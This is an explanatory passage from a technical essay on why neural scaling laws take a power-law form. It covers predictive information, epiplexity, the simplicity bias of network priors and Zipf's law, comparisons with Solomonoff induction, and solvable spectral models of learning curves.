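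*Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli* (Cho, 2020) uses the coin to suggest that neural scaling laws might follow from the log loss itself and have little to do with networks or tasks. Cho acknowledged that his derivation made unreasonable assumptions. The coin does produce a power law, but with an exponent of 1. The data exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured were all below 0.5 and differed from task to task, so the choice of loss cannot be the whole explanation.

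Reaching the limit may also take very many examples. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) studies a probability distribution built from sin(αx), where α may lie anywhere between zero and a large maximum. With few data points, some wrong and very large α usually fits best, because a fast enough wave can put almost every point near a crest. More data eventually rule out such values, and the excess loss then approaches 1/(2n). No single number of examples is enough for every range of α, so the number needed can't be worked out from the learning coefficient, which determines only the end of the learning curve.

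Language models appear to be far from the stage where excess loss falls as 1/n. For k = 70 billion parameters and n = 1.4 trillion tokens, k/(2n) is 0.025 nats. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the data term of the Chinchilla formula is 0.075 nats, three times as large, and it falls with an exponent of 0.366 instead of 1. If a Bayesian learner used this fixed network, its excess loss over the best the network can do would eventually fall as 1/n. The Chinchilla data term must therefore describe an earlier stage, a training method less efficient than Bayesian learning, or both.

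### Classes that keep revealing detail

Exponents below 1 arise naturally when a class has no fixed dimension. Return to the curves whose slope is at most 1, and suppose the learner sees them at random points with some noise. It starts with equal probability on each of the 2^(1/ε) zigzags. One of them is within ε of the truth, and for noise of a suitable size this costs at most about ε² nats per example. The total is then at most

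nε² + 0.69/ε

A small ε makes the first term small and the second large. The sum is smallest when ε³ = 0.69/(2n). With 1,000 examples, the best ε is about 0.07, so the learner is in effect fitting 14 pieces, and the excess loss is about 0.005 nats. With a million examples, the best ε is about 0.007, so the learner is in effect fitting 140 pieces, and the excess is about 0.00005 nats. A thousand times more data reduces the excess by a factor of 100, which is a power law with exponent 2/3. The learner never finishes, because each improvement in precision lets it fit more pieces.

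The same balance for d inputs and s derivatives sets ε² equal to ε^(−d/s)/n, apart from constants. Solving for ε² gives an excess loss that falls as

n^(−2s/(2s + d))

This is the standard rate for learning smooth functions from noisy examples, and no method can beat it by more than a constant factor on the hardest functions in the class.

| Class | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
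|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of parameters | 1 | 2 times |
| One input, one derivative | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| Four inputs, four derivatives | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| Four inputs, one derivative | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Ten inputs, one derivative | 0.17 | 64 times |

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. The exponent depends only on the ratio of d to s, which is why it is the same in the second and third rows. The exponent alone therefore cannot distinguish a problem with few inputs and rough functions from one with many inputs and smooth functions.

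### Predictive information

The rates so far assume a class of functions chosen in advance. Bialek and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a property of the data. They define predictive information as the mutual information between a sequence's past and its entire future, which is the number of bits that knowing the past would save in describing the future.

They first simulated three chains of a billion spins, where each spin pointed up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced one another with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, spins also influenced distant spins. These influences had many random strengths, which were weaker on average at greater distances and also changed every 400,000 spins.

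The entropy of a stretch of spins grew in proportion to its length in all three chains, so their plots looked alike. The differences became visible only after Bialek and colleagues subtracted the proportional part, which is what the irreducible loss contributes to the total. The remainder, called the predictive information, stayed constant in the first chain, where only the last spin helps to predict the next. In the second, it grew as the logarithm of the length, because there was one interaction strength to estimate ever more precisely. In the third, it grew as a power of the length, because longer stretches revealed weaker and more distant influences.

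The learning curve follows exactly from the predictive information. Let S(n) be the average number of nats needed to encode n observations. Encoding the next observation takes S(n + 1) − S(n) nats on average. Subtracting the floor gives the excess loss, which is the amount by which the predictive information grows with one more example. If the predictive information is (k/2) ln n, the excess loss is approximately k/(2n), the rate for a regular model. If the predictive information grows as n^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the excess loss falls as n^(γ − 1).

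A data exponent β thus corresponds to γ = 1 − β. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 gives γ = 0.634, and Hoffmann and colleagues' original value of 0.285 gives 0.715. If these values of γ describe the text itself, doubling the text makes 55 or 64 per cent more structure available to learn. A richer source has a larger γ and a flatter learning curve. At γ = 1 the curve is flat, because the structure available to learn grows in proportion to the data.

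Bialek and colleagues worked out one power-law case in full. The learner estimates a smooth probability distribution over a single variable, using a prior that penalises steep changes. The predictive information grows as √n, so the excess loss falls as 1/√n. In effect, the learner divides the variable's range into about √n bins and estimates one number for each. A model with k parameters has an excess loss of k/(2n), so replacing k by √n gives the same 1/√n scaling. Functions drawn from this prior are as jagged as a random walk, which counts as having half a derivative (s = 1/2). With d = 1, the smoothness formula also gives an exponent of 1/2.

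This calculation assumes that the learner makes the best possible use of every example. A network trained by gradient descent might not, in which case its measured curve would fall more slowly than an ideal learner's, and 1 − β would overestimate how fast the learnable structure grows.

### The area under a learning curve

The excess loss is the growth in predictive information per example, so adding it up over all examples gives the total predictive information. On a plot of loss against tokens seen, this total is the area between the curve and the level the curve would reach with unlimited data.

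A second argument connects area to description length without assuming an ideal learner. Suppose a sender transmits a text to a receiver, and both start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, with a code length equal to the loss on that token. Both then train their copies on that token in the same way and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has the text and a copy of the trained network. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training.

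If the receiver had had the trained network from the start, sending each token would have taken only as many nats as the final loss. The actual message is longer by the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and this area estimates how many nats it took to convey the trained network. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once and then stays level. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training.

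For a data term B/n^β, the two areas after D tokens are

area above the limit for unlimited data = B × D^(1 − β) / (1 − β)

area above the final loss = β × B × D^(1 − β) / (1 − β)

The second area is always β times the first, so when this exponent is small, most of the first area comes from the excess loss that remains at the end. The table gives both areas for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Refitted constants | Original constants |
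|---|---|---|
| Data term at the end of training (nats per token) | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| Area above the limit for unlimited data (nats) | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| The same in gigabytes | 30 | 50 |
| Area above the final loss (nats) | 0.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.8 × 10¹¹ |
| The same in gigabytes | 11 | 14 |

The formula gives absurd losses of hundreds of nats for the first few tokens, but under the refitted constants the first billion tokens contribute only about 1 per cent of the area above the limit and less than 3 per cent of the area above the final loss. The area above the final loss is also more practical to use, because anyone with the loss curve of a real run can measure it without estimating the limit.

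Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. By the refitted constants, the structure it learned from its training text would fit into about 8 per cent of that storage, or 1.25 bits per parameter. This shorter description specifies how to repeat the training run, and unpacking it would take as much compute as training did, so the figure does not imply that the other 92 per cent of the weights could be deleted. It does show that parameter count can overstate how much a network has learned, even for a large model trained on a great deal of text.

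### Measuring learned structure

Finzi and colleagues build on this idea with a quantity they call epiplexity. Among all programs that can predict a dataset within a given compute budget, they take the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded using its predictions. The length of this program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner with that budget can extract. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

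The compute limit matters because a string can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be infeasible to learn. A cryptographic random number generator turns a short secret key into a long string of digits, so a short program produces the whole string, but no feasible learner can predict the digits without the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that such strings have nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and close to constant epiplexity.

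Epiplexity measures how much a learner with limited compute can get from data. It was tested on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Transformers had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic behaviour, the loss fell quickly to its minimum and epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss never fell and epiplexity was also low. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short to write down, so the length of the program that generates the data does not determine the data's epiplexity.

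Finzi and colleagues make a quick estimate of epiplexity from the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They say this method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound on a description length from another, and the difference need not be a bound on anything. They also use a slower method, in which a second network learns from text generated by the first. This method measures the information needed to guide the second network at each step, which gives an explicit code for its weights. The quick estimate is typically several times larger than the slower one, although the two usually rank datasets in a similar order. The 11 gigabytes for Chinchilla may therefore be several times too high.

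With the slower method, they compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 per cent of it was random detail such as the exact brightness of pixels.

They then applied the area formula to published scaling laws. For a trillion tokens and unlimited compute, their constants give about 6 × 10¹⁰ nats for language and between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ for images and video. Language has the smallest data exponent, 0.285, compared with 0.40 to 0.82 for the others. On this measure, a small exponent indicates that there is more to learn, as it does for Bialek and colleagues.

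However, the area also grows if a poor training method makes the loss fall more gradually to the same final value, even though the network has learned nothing extra. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the model sizes and training settings that give the shortest total description, but they search only among transformers trained in a particular way.

The measured complexity can also depend on the compute budget. In another experiment with rule 54, one group of networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while another wrote out intermediate rows first. At low budgets, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose with compute, probably because the networks were learning more kinds of pattern and collision. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks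 had found the short rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. The researchers expect such drops to be rare for natural data at realistic budgets, where more compute should usually reveal more structure.

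## The prior over functions that networks have

A Bayesian learner needs little data if its prior gives high probability to functions that predict well. A neural network's prior over functions depends on its architecture and the distribution of its initial weights. Researchers have estimated this prior for small networks and found a strong bias towards simple functions. Some argue that networks approximate an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964.

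### Sampling the prior

To measure the prior, a program draws every weight at random, runs the network on every possible input and records the outputs. It repeats this millions of times and counts how often each function appears. The counts are informative only if some functions appear more than once, so the set of possible inputs has to be small.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, with about 2,000 parameters in total, and could express almost all of these functions.

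If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion samples would be less than 1 in 10¹⁸. In the experiment, many functions appeared repeatedly. After ranking them from most to least frequent, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (88.7 × r)

This inverse relation between frequency and rank is Zipf's law. The constant 88.7, the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, is fixed by the requirement that the probabilities add up to about 1, so the fit had no adjustable constants. Under this law, the function at rank 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 89,000, and the least likely function about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

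Even 10 billion samples cover only about the first hundred million ranks, so the evidence for the rest is indirect. Under the law, the sampled functions hold about 22 per cent of the probability, and the remaining functions must hold the other 78 per cent. If the curve fell much faster beyond the sampled ranks, the probabilities would sum to well under 1.

### Probability and complexity

The most frequent functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the new patterns in the list of 128 outputs. "Copy the first input" has low complexity because its list is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones.

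They expected this result from a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for many kinds of input-output map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(b − cK)

Here K is the estimated complexity of the function f, and b and c are constants that do not depend on f. The bound follows from the efficient code in the previous section, which gives probable functions short codewords. The architecture and the distribution of the weights determine the code, so a short specification of them, together with the codeword, describes the function completely. A function that appears once in a thousand samples therefore needs only about 10 bits plus a fixed amount, so it cannot be very complex.

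Experiments show that networks are biased, but the bound does not prove it. A uniform prior would also satisfy the bound, since every function would then have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and a description of about 128 bits. The bound also allows a simple function to be improbable.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the prior to limit the error on new data. Let p be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. If a learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to the prior, then with 95 per cent confidence its expected error ε satisfies

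−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(40m)) / (m − 1)

With 1,000 yes-or-no labels and p = 10⁻²⁰, the error is at most 5.5 per cent. Under a uniform prior, p would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the limit would be about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

### How strong the bias must be

Something other than the simplicity bias might explain why networks work. Testing this requires weakening the bias in an otherwise similar network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this by increasing the initial weights of a ten-layer network of tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. When these weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. The researchers varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8, estimated the priors from 10⁸ samples, and found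 that larger weights weakened the simplicity bias.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fit every training label, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with a standard deviation of 8 made significantly more errors than those with a standard deviation of 1. On very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the training labels did no better than chance, because exactly half of those 2⁶⁴ functions output 1 on any unseen input.

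Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the weaker bias, at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to outweigh the larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−cK), their combined probability is proportional to 2^((1 − c)K). Every level of complexity therefore has the same share of the prior when c = 1, and complex functions have most of it when c is smaller.

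To see how sharp the change is, consider an idealised case where exactly 2^K functions have complexity K, for every K from 0 to 127. These are all but one of the 2^128 functions.

| Strength of the bias, c | Probability of the simplest function | Share of the prior on functions with K below 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.66 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.012 |
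| 1 | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the simplest function is about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, as in the network with large weights, yet almost all the prior probability is on complex functions. With a standard deviation of 1, the measured prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity, as in the row for c = 1.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit above the complexity of the target steadily increased the error of the learner with no bias, but made little difference to the strongly biased network. A large model space is therefore harmful only if the prior gives its complex functions enough weight, so the number of functions alone does not determine whether a network will learn well.

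The prior also predicted which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits all 64 examples in a training set about once in 850 cases. Multiplying the probability of fitting the examples by the prior for each level of complexity gave a distribution close to that of 1,000 networks trained by a form of gradient descent.

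Image classifiers behaved similarly. Networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs made more errors when their initial weights were larger. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

### Zipf's law and learning

Zipf's law follows from the same cancellation. If there are about 2^K functions with complexity up to K, a function of complexity K has a rank r of about 2^K. A probability proportional to 2^(−K) is then proportional to 1/r. More generally, a bias of strength c gives a probability proportional to 1/r^c.

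In the University of Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) tested for Zipf's law in fully connected, convolutional, residual and graph networks and in transformers. Each test recorded the yes-or-no labels that random networks gave to a fixed set of 20 or 100 inputs. With 20 inputs, only about a million labellings are possible, so 10⁸ samples can reveal nearly the whole curve. The curve followed the law except for the few most likely functions and the rarest ones, which were rarer than the law predicts.

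The order of the functions differed between architectures, and the order determines what a network learns easily. A prior can follow Zipf's law and still not lead to good learning, which Mingard shows with a prior of the following kind. Suppose we draw a number between 0 and 1 at random and then label each of 128 inputs 1 with that probability. Every possible count of ones is equally likely, so "always 0" has a probability of 1/129, while a particular function with 64 ones has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. This prior follows Zipf's law roughly, in steps. But a learner that uses it can only estimate how common each label is, because the prior ignores which inputs resemble one another.

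Mingard also proves that a prior flatter than Zipf's law prevents a learner from reaching zero error. The theorem concerns a Bayesian learner with yes-or-no labels and a prior proportional to 1/r^c. The learner sees a fixed share q of all possible inputs, and the number of inputs grows without limit. To make the result as strong as possible, the proof ranks the functions by their similarity to the correct one, which is the most helpful order a prior could have. If c is below 1, the error on the unseen inputs still stays above a positive limit. When the learner must fit every training label, this limit is the ε that solves

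ln(1/ε − 1) = c × ln(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1)

The equation gives the error rate at which the number of functions that fit the data, multiplied by the prior probability of each, is largest. Below this rate, the number of functions grows faster with error than their probability falls, so the many slightly wrong functions together outweigh the correct one. If the learner has seen half of the inputs, the rate is 29 per cent for c = 0.5, 14 per cent for c = 0.7 and 0.2 per cent for c = 0.9. A prior slightly flatter than Zipf's law could therefore still work well in the best case, although a real prior does not rank functions in the best possible order.

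A prior steeper than Zipf's law causes a different problem. If the learner allows for some wrong labels in the training data, it tends to treat correct labels as mistakes when they point to an improbable function. For example, with c = 1.5 and the functions in random order, a learner that assumes 4.7 per cent of labels are wrong ends up getting 11.9 per cent of its training labels wrong. Mingard proves a similar result for any order, but only for some target functions.

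These theorems do not cover gradient descent. Mingard explains Zipf's law in very wide networks by showing that a few hidden quantities determine most of their random output, much as one random number determined the labels in the example above. For networks of ordinary width, the law has been measured but not proved.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's prior comes from a similar sampling procedure, with random programs instead of random weights. A universal computer, which can run any program, is given random bits as its program. The prior probability of an output is the probability that the computer prints it. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so outputs with short programs are the most probable.

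Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning with this prior. If a program of N bits generates the data, the learner makes fewer than N wrong predictions, no matter how long the data continue. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce more output.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that some evidence suggests the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Mingard proves that Solomonoff's prior approaches Zipf's law for complex outputs, but this only weakly supports the comparison, because the useless prior above also roughly follows the law. The stronger arguments concern the volume of parameter space, the size of the weights and training on the output of random programs.

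### The argument from parameter volume

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers programs that are all T bits long. If the computer needs only the first ℓ bits to compute a function, the remaining T − ℓ can take any value, so 2^(T − ℓ) of the 2^T programs compute that function. Their share is 2^(−ℓ), so choosing a program uniformly at random favours functions that need few bits. Networks may favour simple functions for a similar reason, because a simple function constrains few of the weights and so occupies a large volume of parameter space.

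Bushnaq turns this idea into a bound on prediction error, using almost the same calculation as the previous section did for the speed of learning. Over N labels, the total loss of a Bayesian learner exceeds that of any good setting of the weights by at most log₂(1/V) + Nε bits. Here V is the fraction of parameter space in which the network's answers match that setting's to within ε bits on every possible input. Because this calculation requires close agreement on every input, and not just on average as the earlier one did, the bound still holds if the new inputs differ from the training data.

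Suppose that only 10 of a network's million weights matter, and each of them must fall in an interval one thousandth as wide as its range. Then V is 10⁻³⁰ and log₂(1/V) is about 100 bits, with no contribution from the other 999,990 weights. With 10,000 labels, the total is about 0.01 bits per label, plus ε.

The bound is a theorem, but the comparison with Solomonoff also requires every function with a short program to occupy a large volume of parameter space. Bushnaq states this as a conjecture and thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A polynomial with adjustable coefficients also has a parameter space, but there is little reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs.

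Ebtekar and colleagues cite a weaker result, proved by Buzaglo and others, that functions a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's parameter space. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies the same effect in deep networks with continuous weights and some wrong training labels. A narrow network resembles a small circuit, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this bias toward narrow networks extends to all short programs.

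### Weight decay in looped networks

Most large training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects small weights to short programs. Its theorem applies to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, have unlimited memory and store each weight at a fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total size of weights that can compute it becomes proportional to K / log₂ K as K grows.

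In one direction of the proof, a network with k nonzero weights can be described in about k log₂ k bits, because most of the information is in the weights' positions, and each position takes about log₂ k bits to record. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the positions of the nonzero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, although it becomes accurate only for much longer programs.

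If training found the best possible solution under a suitable amount of weight decay, the resulting network would therefore compress the data almost as well as the single most probable function under Solomonoff's prior. Musat does not show that training finds this solution.

The theorem also gives little support to the idea that random weights produce Solomonoff's prior. Musat considered looped networks of increasing width with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost no network outputs anything. If that number grows without limit, networks with small total weights become vanishingly rare. Whether networks in the second case could still have a useful prior over programs is an open question.

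### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks Solomonoff's prior directly. They generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. They proved that, with unlimited data, a network that reached the lowest possible loss would match a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on program length and running time. The proof assumes that the network can represent this prior and that training finds it.

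Larger networks had lower losses, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the lengths of the programs that had produced the data. Output from longer programs was harder to predict. The transformers also became slightly more accurate on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In separate experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers directly on those tasks with sequences of 256 symbols. These transformers failed to generalize to sequences of 1,024 symbols, which a network that had identified the underlying programs would have continued correctly.

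These networks learned to favour short programs from 64 million training sequences. The experiment is evidence that a trained network can partly imitate Solomonoff induction, but it doesn't show whether a network with random weights already favours short programs.

### The choice of complexity measure

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so all the experiments use substitutes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers often choose these measures because they let them compare functions, even though other definitions of simplicity exist. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, although the measures differed in which regularities they detected.

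A function can be simple in the sense of having a short program and still be very hard for networks to learn. Parity, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, is a well-known example. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof that for a common type of network with one hidden layer, the difficulty of learning parity grows exponentially with the number of inputs that affect the output.

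A deeper objection, which Sterkenburg (2026) makes in *Solomonoff induction*, is that saying networks approximate Solomonoff induction rules nothing out unless one also specifies a universal computer. There are infinitely many universal computers, and each defines its own version of Solomonoff's prior. For any learning method that can run on a computer, one can design a universal computer for which the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

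Changing the computer changes complexity by at most a constant, but for seven-input functions that constant can easily be larger than the whole description, which needs at most about 128 bits plus overhead. The usual reply, that the constant matters less as the data grow, therefore does not help here. Sterkenburg accepts that a prior resembling a standard compression method is an interesting finding, but thinks researchers should ask which data this particular bias suits.

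Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the computer so that program length is measured relative to all the information the learner can already access. Someone with an internet connection, for example, can specify the whole of *Hamlet* with a short command. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction defined this way by at most the number of bits of information its own code contains about the data, plus a small constant. This makes Solomonoff induction a less arbitrary ideal, but they describe the evidence that real networks approach it as preliminary.

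### Gradient descent and random sampling

The sampled prior describes untrained networks. It exactly predicts the result of training only if training works like drawing random weights until a network fits the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent approximates this process.

Drawing networks at random until one fits the data would sometimes be practical. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the prior probability of fitting the data. If the target is the function at rank 1,000 under Zipf's law for seven inputs, the average is at most about 89,000 attempts. For complex targets, the number is so large that random drawing would never find a solution, and gradient descent has to find one instead.

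Mingard and colleagues rely on an earlier comparison, which found that gradient descent and random sampling choose functions with similar probabilities, to a first approximation. But *Deep lifts* lists exceptions. In some settings, widening a network improves the results of gradient descent but not those of random sampling, and gradient methods beat random sampling on some matrix problems.

Parity suggests why gradient descent and random sampling of parameters can differ. If a label depends on the parity of ten inputs, any nine of them give no information about it. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes that each lower the loss, but a partial solution to parity doesn't lower it. Random sampling doesn't need partial solutions, so its success depends only on the fraction of parameter space that computes the function.

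Training settings also affect which functions a network is likely to learn. Mingard estimated the prior that would make a Bayesian learner choose the same functions as gradient descent. With very small steps, this prior followed Zipf's law and ranked functions in nearly the same order as the initial prior. Larger steps could make it steeper than Zipf's law, and strong weight decay also changed which functions a small network was likely to learn. The initial prior is therefore a better guide to networks whose weights move little during training.

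### Small networks and fixed circuits

The direct measurements cover yes-or-no labels on at most 128 inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a strong correlation between probability and simplicity in a four-layer image network, using the labels it gave to 1,000 photographs. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens after each of an immense number of possible texts, so counting how often each function recurs is infeasible. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

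Another objection is that training searches over the weights of a fixed circuit, whereas Solomonoff's prior covers programs of every length. Bushnaq's argument addresses the difference in length, since a prior over programs of equal length still favours simple functions when most of the programs' bits are unused. The difference in running time is harder to remove. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations for each prediction, so it cannot compute a function whose short program runs for much longer, unless some faster method exists. The functions such a network can favour are therefore better described as those with small circuits than as those with short programs. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can run for longer, and can simulate a universal computer with limited time and memory. Bushnaq originally thought this would be enough to prove the missing conjecture,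 but the proof turned out to be harder.

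## From a prior over functions to a power law

A prior over functions describes only where learning starts. Predicting a learning curve also requires knowing how quickly examples or computation narrow down the choice of function. In one account, the network learns the strongest parts of its prior first. Another treats training as a search through programs in order of length. Solomonoff's theory also limits the total excess loss, which restricts how long a power law can last.

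### Learning the strongest directions first

The output of a very wide network with random weights is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so its value at any input follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Its values at several inputs are jointly Gaussian, and similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. This prior over functions splits into independent directions. If the inputs lie on a circle, for example, the directions are waves, and a random function is a sum of waves with random heights. The slow waves are usually taller than the fast ones.

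Number the directions from strongest to weakest. In many cases the variance of the height in direction i is roughly proportional to

1 / i^(1 + r)

for some positive r. A larger r means that the prior favours smoother functions.

Suppose the training labels contain no noise. Each example supplies one equation about the unknown heights, so n examples can settle about n of them. These are mainly the strongest directions, because the prior makes large heights more probable there. The remaining squared error is the variance in all the other directions:

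1 / (n + 1)^(1 + r) + 1 / (n + 2)^(1 + r) + … ≈ 1 / (r × n^r)

The error therefore falls as a power law in the number of examples, with exponent r. For r = 0.5, the sum is about 0.20 after 100 examples and 0.020 after 10,000.

This result assumes that the target function is a typical draw from the prior. The table keeps the prior at r = 0.5 and varies the target.

| Examples | Typical target | Smoother target | Spread-out target |
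|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.000001 | 0.063 |
| Exponent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The smoother target has a squared height of 1/i² in direction i. The spread-out target has the same list of heights as the typical one, but its k-th strongest direction is number k² in the prior's order, and its height is zero in the directions in between. Ten thousand examples therefore reach only its 100 strongest directions. The exponent depends on how well the prior's order matches the target. The essay *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) explains scaling with an explicit assumption of this kind, that learning a feature lowers the loss in proportion to the feature's variance.

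Noise also changes the exponent. In text, the next token is partly random, which leaves an uncertainty of about 1/n in the estimate of each height (in suitable units). The learner can recover only the directions whose prior variance is larger than 1/n, and there are about n^(1/(1 + r)) of them. For r = 0.5, a million noisy examples determine about 10,000 directions instead of a million, and the exponent drops from r = 1/2 to r/(1 + r) = 1/3. With r = 2s/d, the noisy exponent is 2s/(2s + d), the rate for smooth functions with d inputs and s derivatives. The refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.366 would correspond to r = 0.577 with noise and r = 0.366 without it.

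### Four regimes

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) works out the noiseless case for both data and parameters. Its target functions are random combinations of a large pool of features, and the learner fits some or all of those features. The sum above assumes that the learned directions are exactly the strongest ones, although a finite sample mixes them slightly. Bahri and colleagues obtained the same exponent without this simplification, using methods from statistical physics. They also found that limiting the number of features has the same effect as limiting the number of examples, so the exponents for data and parameters are equal.

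Their full theory has four regimes, depending on which resource is growing and which is scarce.

| What grows | The other resource | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Small, fixed network | 1 |
| Width of the network | Small, fixed dataset | 1 |
| Data | Effectively unlimited network | Depends on the data, usually below 1 |
| Parameters | Effectively unlimited data | Depends on the data, usually below 1 |

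The first two rows are what Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited regimes, where the loss approaches a limit set by the scarce resource. With a fixed network, for instance, the average over D training examples fluctuates with a variance of about 1/D, and the loss differs from its limit by a similar amount. The exponent is 1 for any dataset, as long as the limit exists and the loss changes smoothly near it. The last two rows are the resolution-limited regimes, where extra data or parameters let the model capture finer detail. These are closer to how developers train large models.

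The Chinchilla formula has no variance-limited regime. Its data term always falls with the same exponent, however small the model, whereas Bahri and colleagues' theory predicts that the exponent changes to 1 once there is far more data than the model can use.

Bahri and colleagues tested the variance-limited predictions on fully connected and convolutional networks. They trained networks with roughly 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several combinations of dataset, architecture and loss. To test the spectral prediction, they fitted models with random, untrained features to images of handwritten digits. Reducing the resolution of the images changed how fast the variances fell, and the exponents for data and parameters changed roughly as predicted.

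The evidence is less direct for ordinary trained image networks. Grouping the 100 categories of a photograph dataset into broader ones changed the error but not the exponent, while adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the networks were mostly learning the structure of the images, whatever the labels. But this result doesn't rule out that the target can matter, because the broader labels may have had the same mix of strong and weak directions as the original ones.

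### A solvable model with an end to the power law

The sum over unlearned directions is a power law only if the list of directions is effectively endless. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied what happens when it is not. In their model, each data point consists of a large number of hidden features whose variances fall as 1/i^(1 + r). The correct answer depends on all of them. The learner sees N random mixtures of the hidden features and fits a linear formula to T examples, with a penalty on large coefficients. If the penalty has the best possible strength and both N and T are well below the number of hidden features, the error closely follows

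L = L₀ × (1/N + 1/T)^r

The error falls as T^(−r) when T is much smaller than N, and as N^(−r) when N is much smaller than T. In both cases, increasing the larger quantity barely helps. The error formula is that of Videau and colleagues with both inner exponents equal to 1 and an outer power of r, so it includes the interaction between model size and data that the Chinchilla formula lacks.

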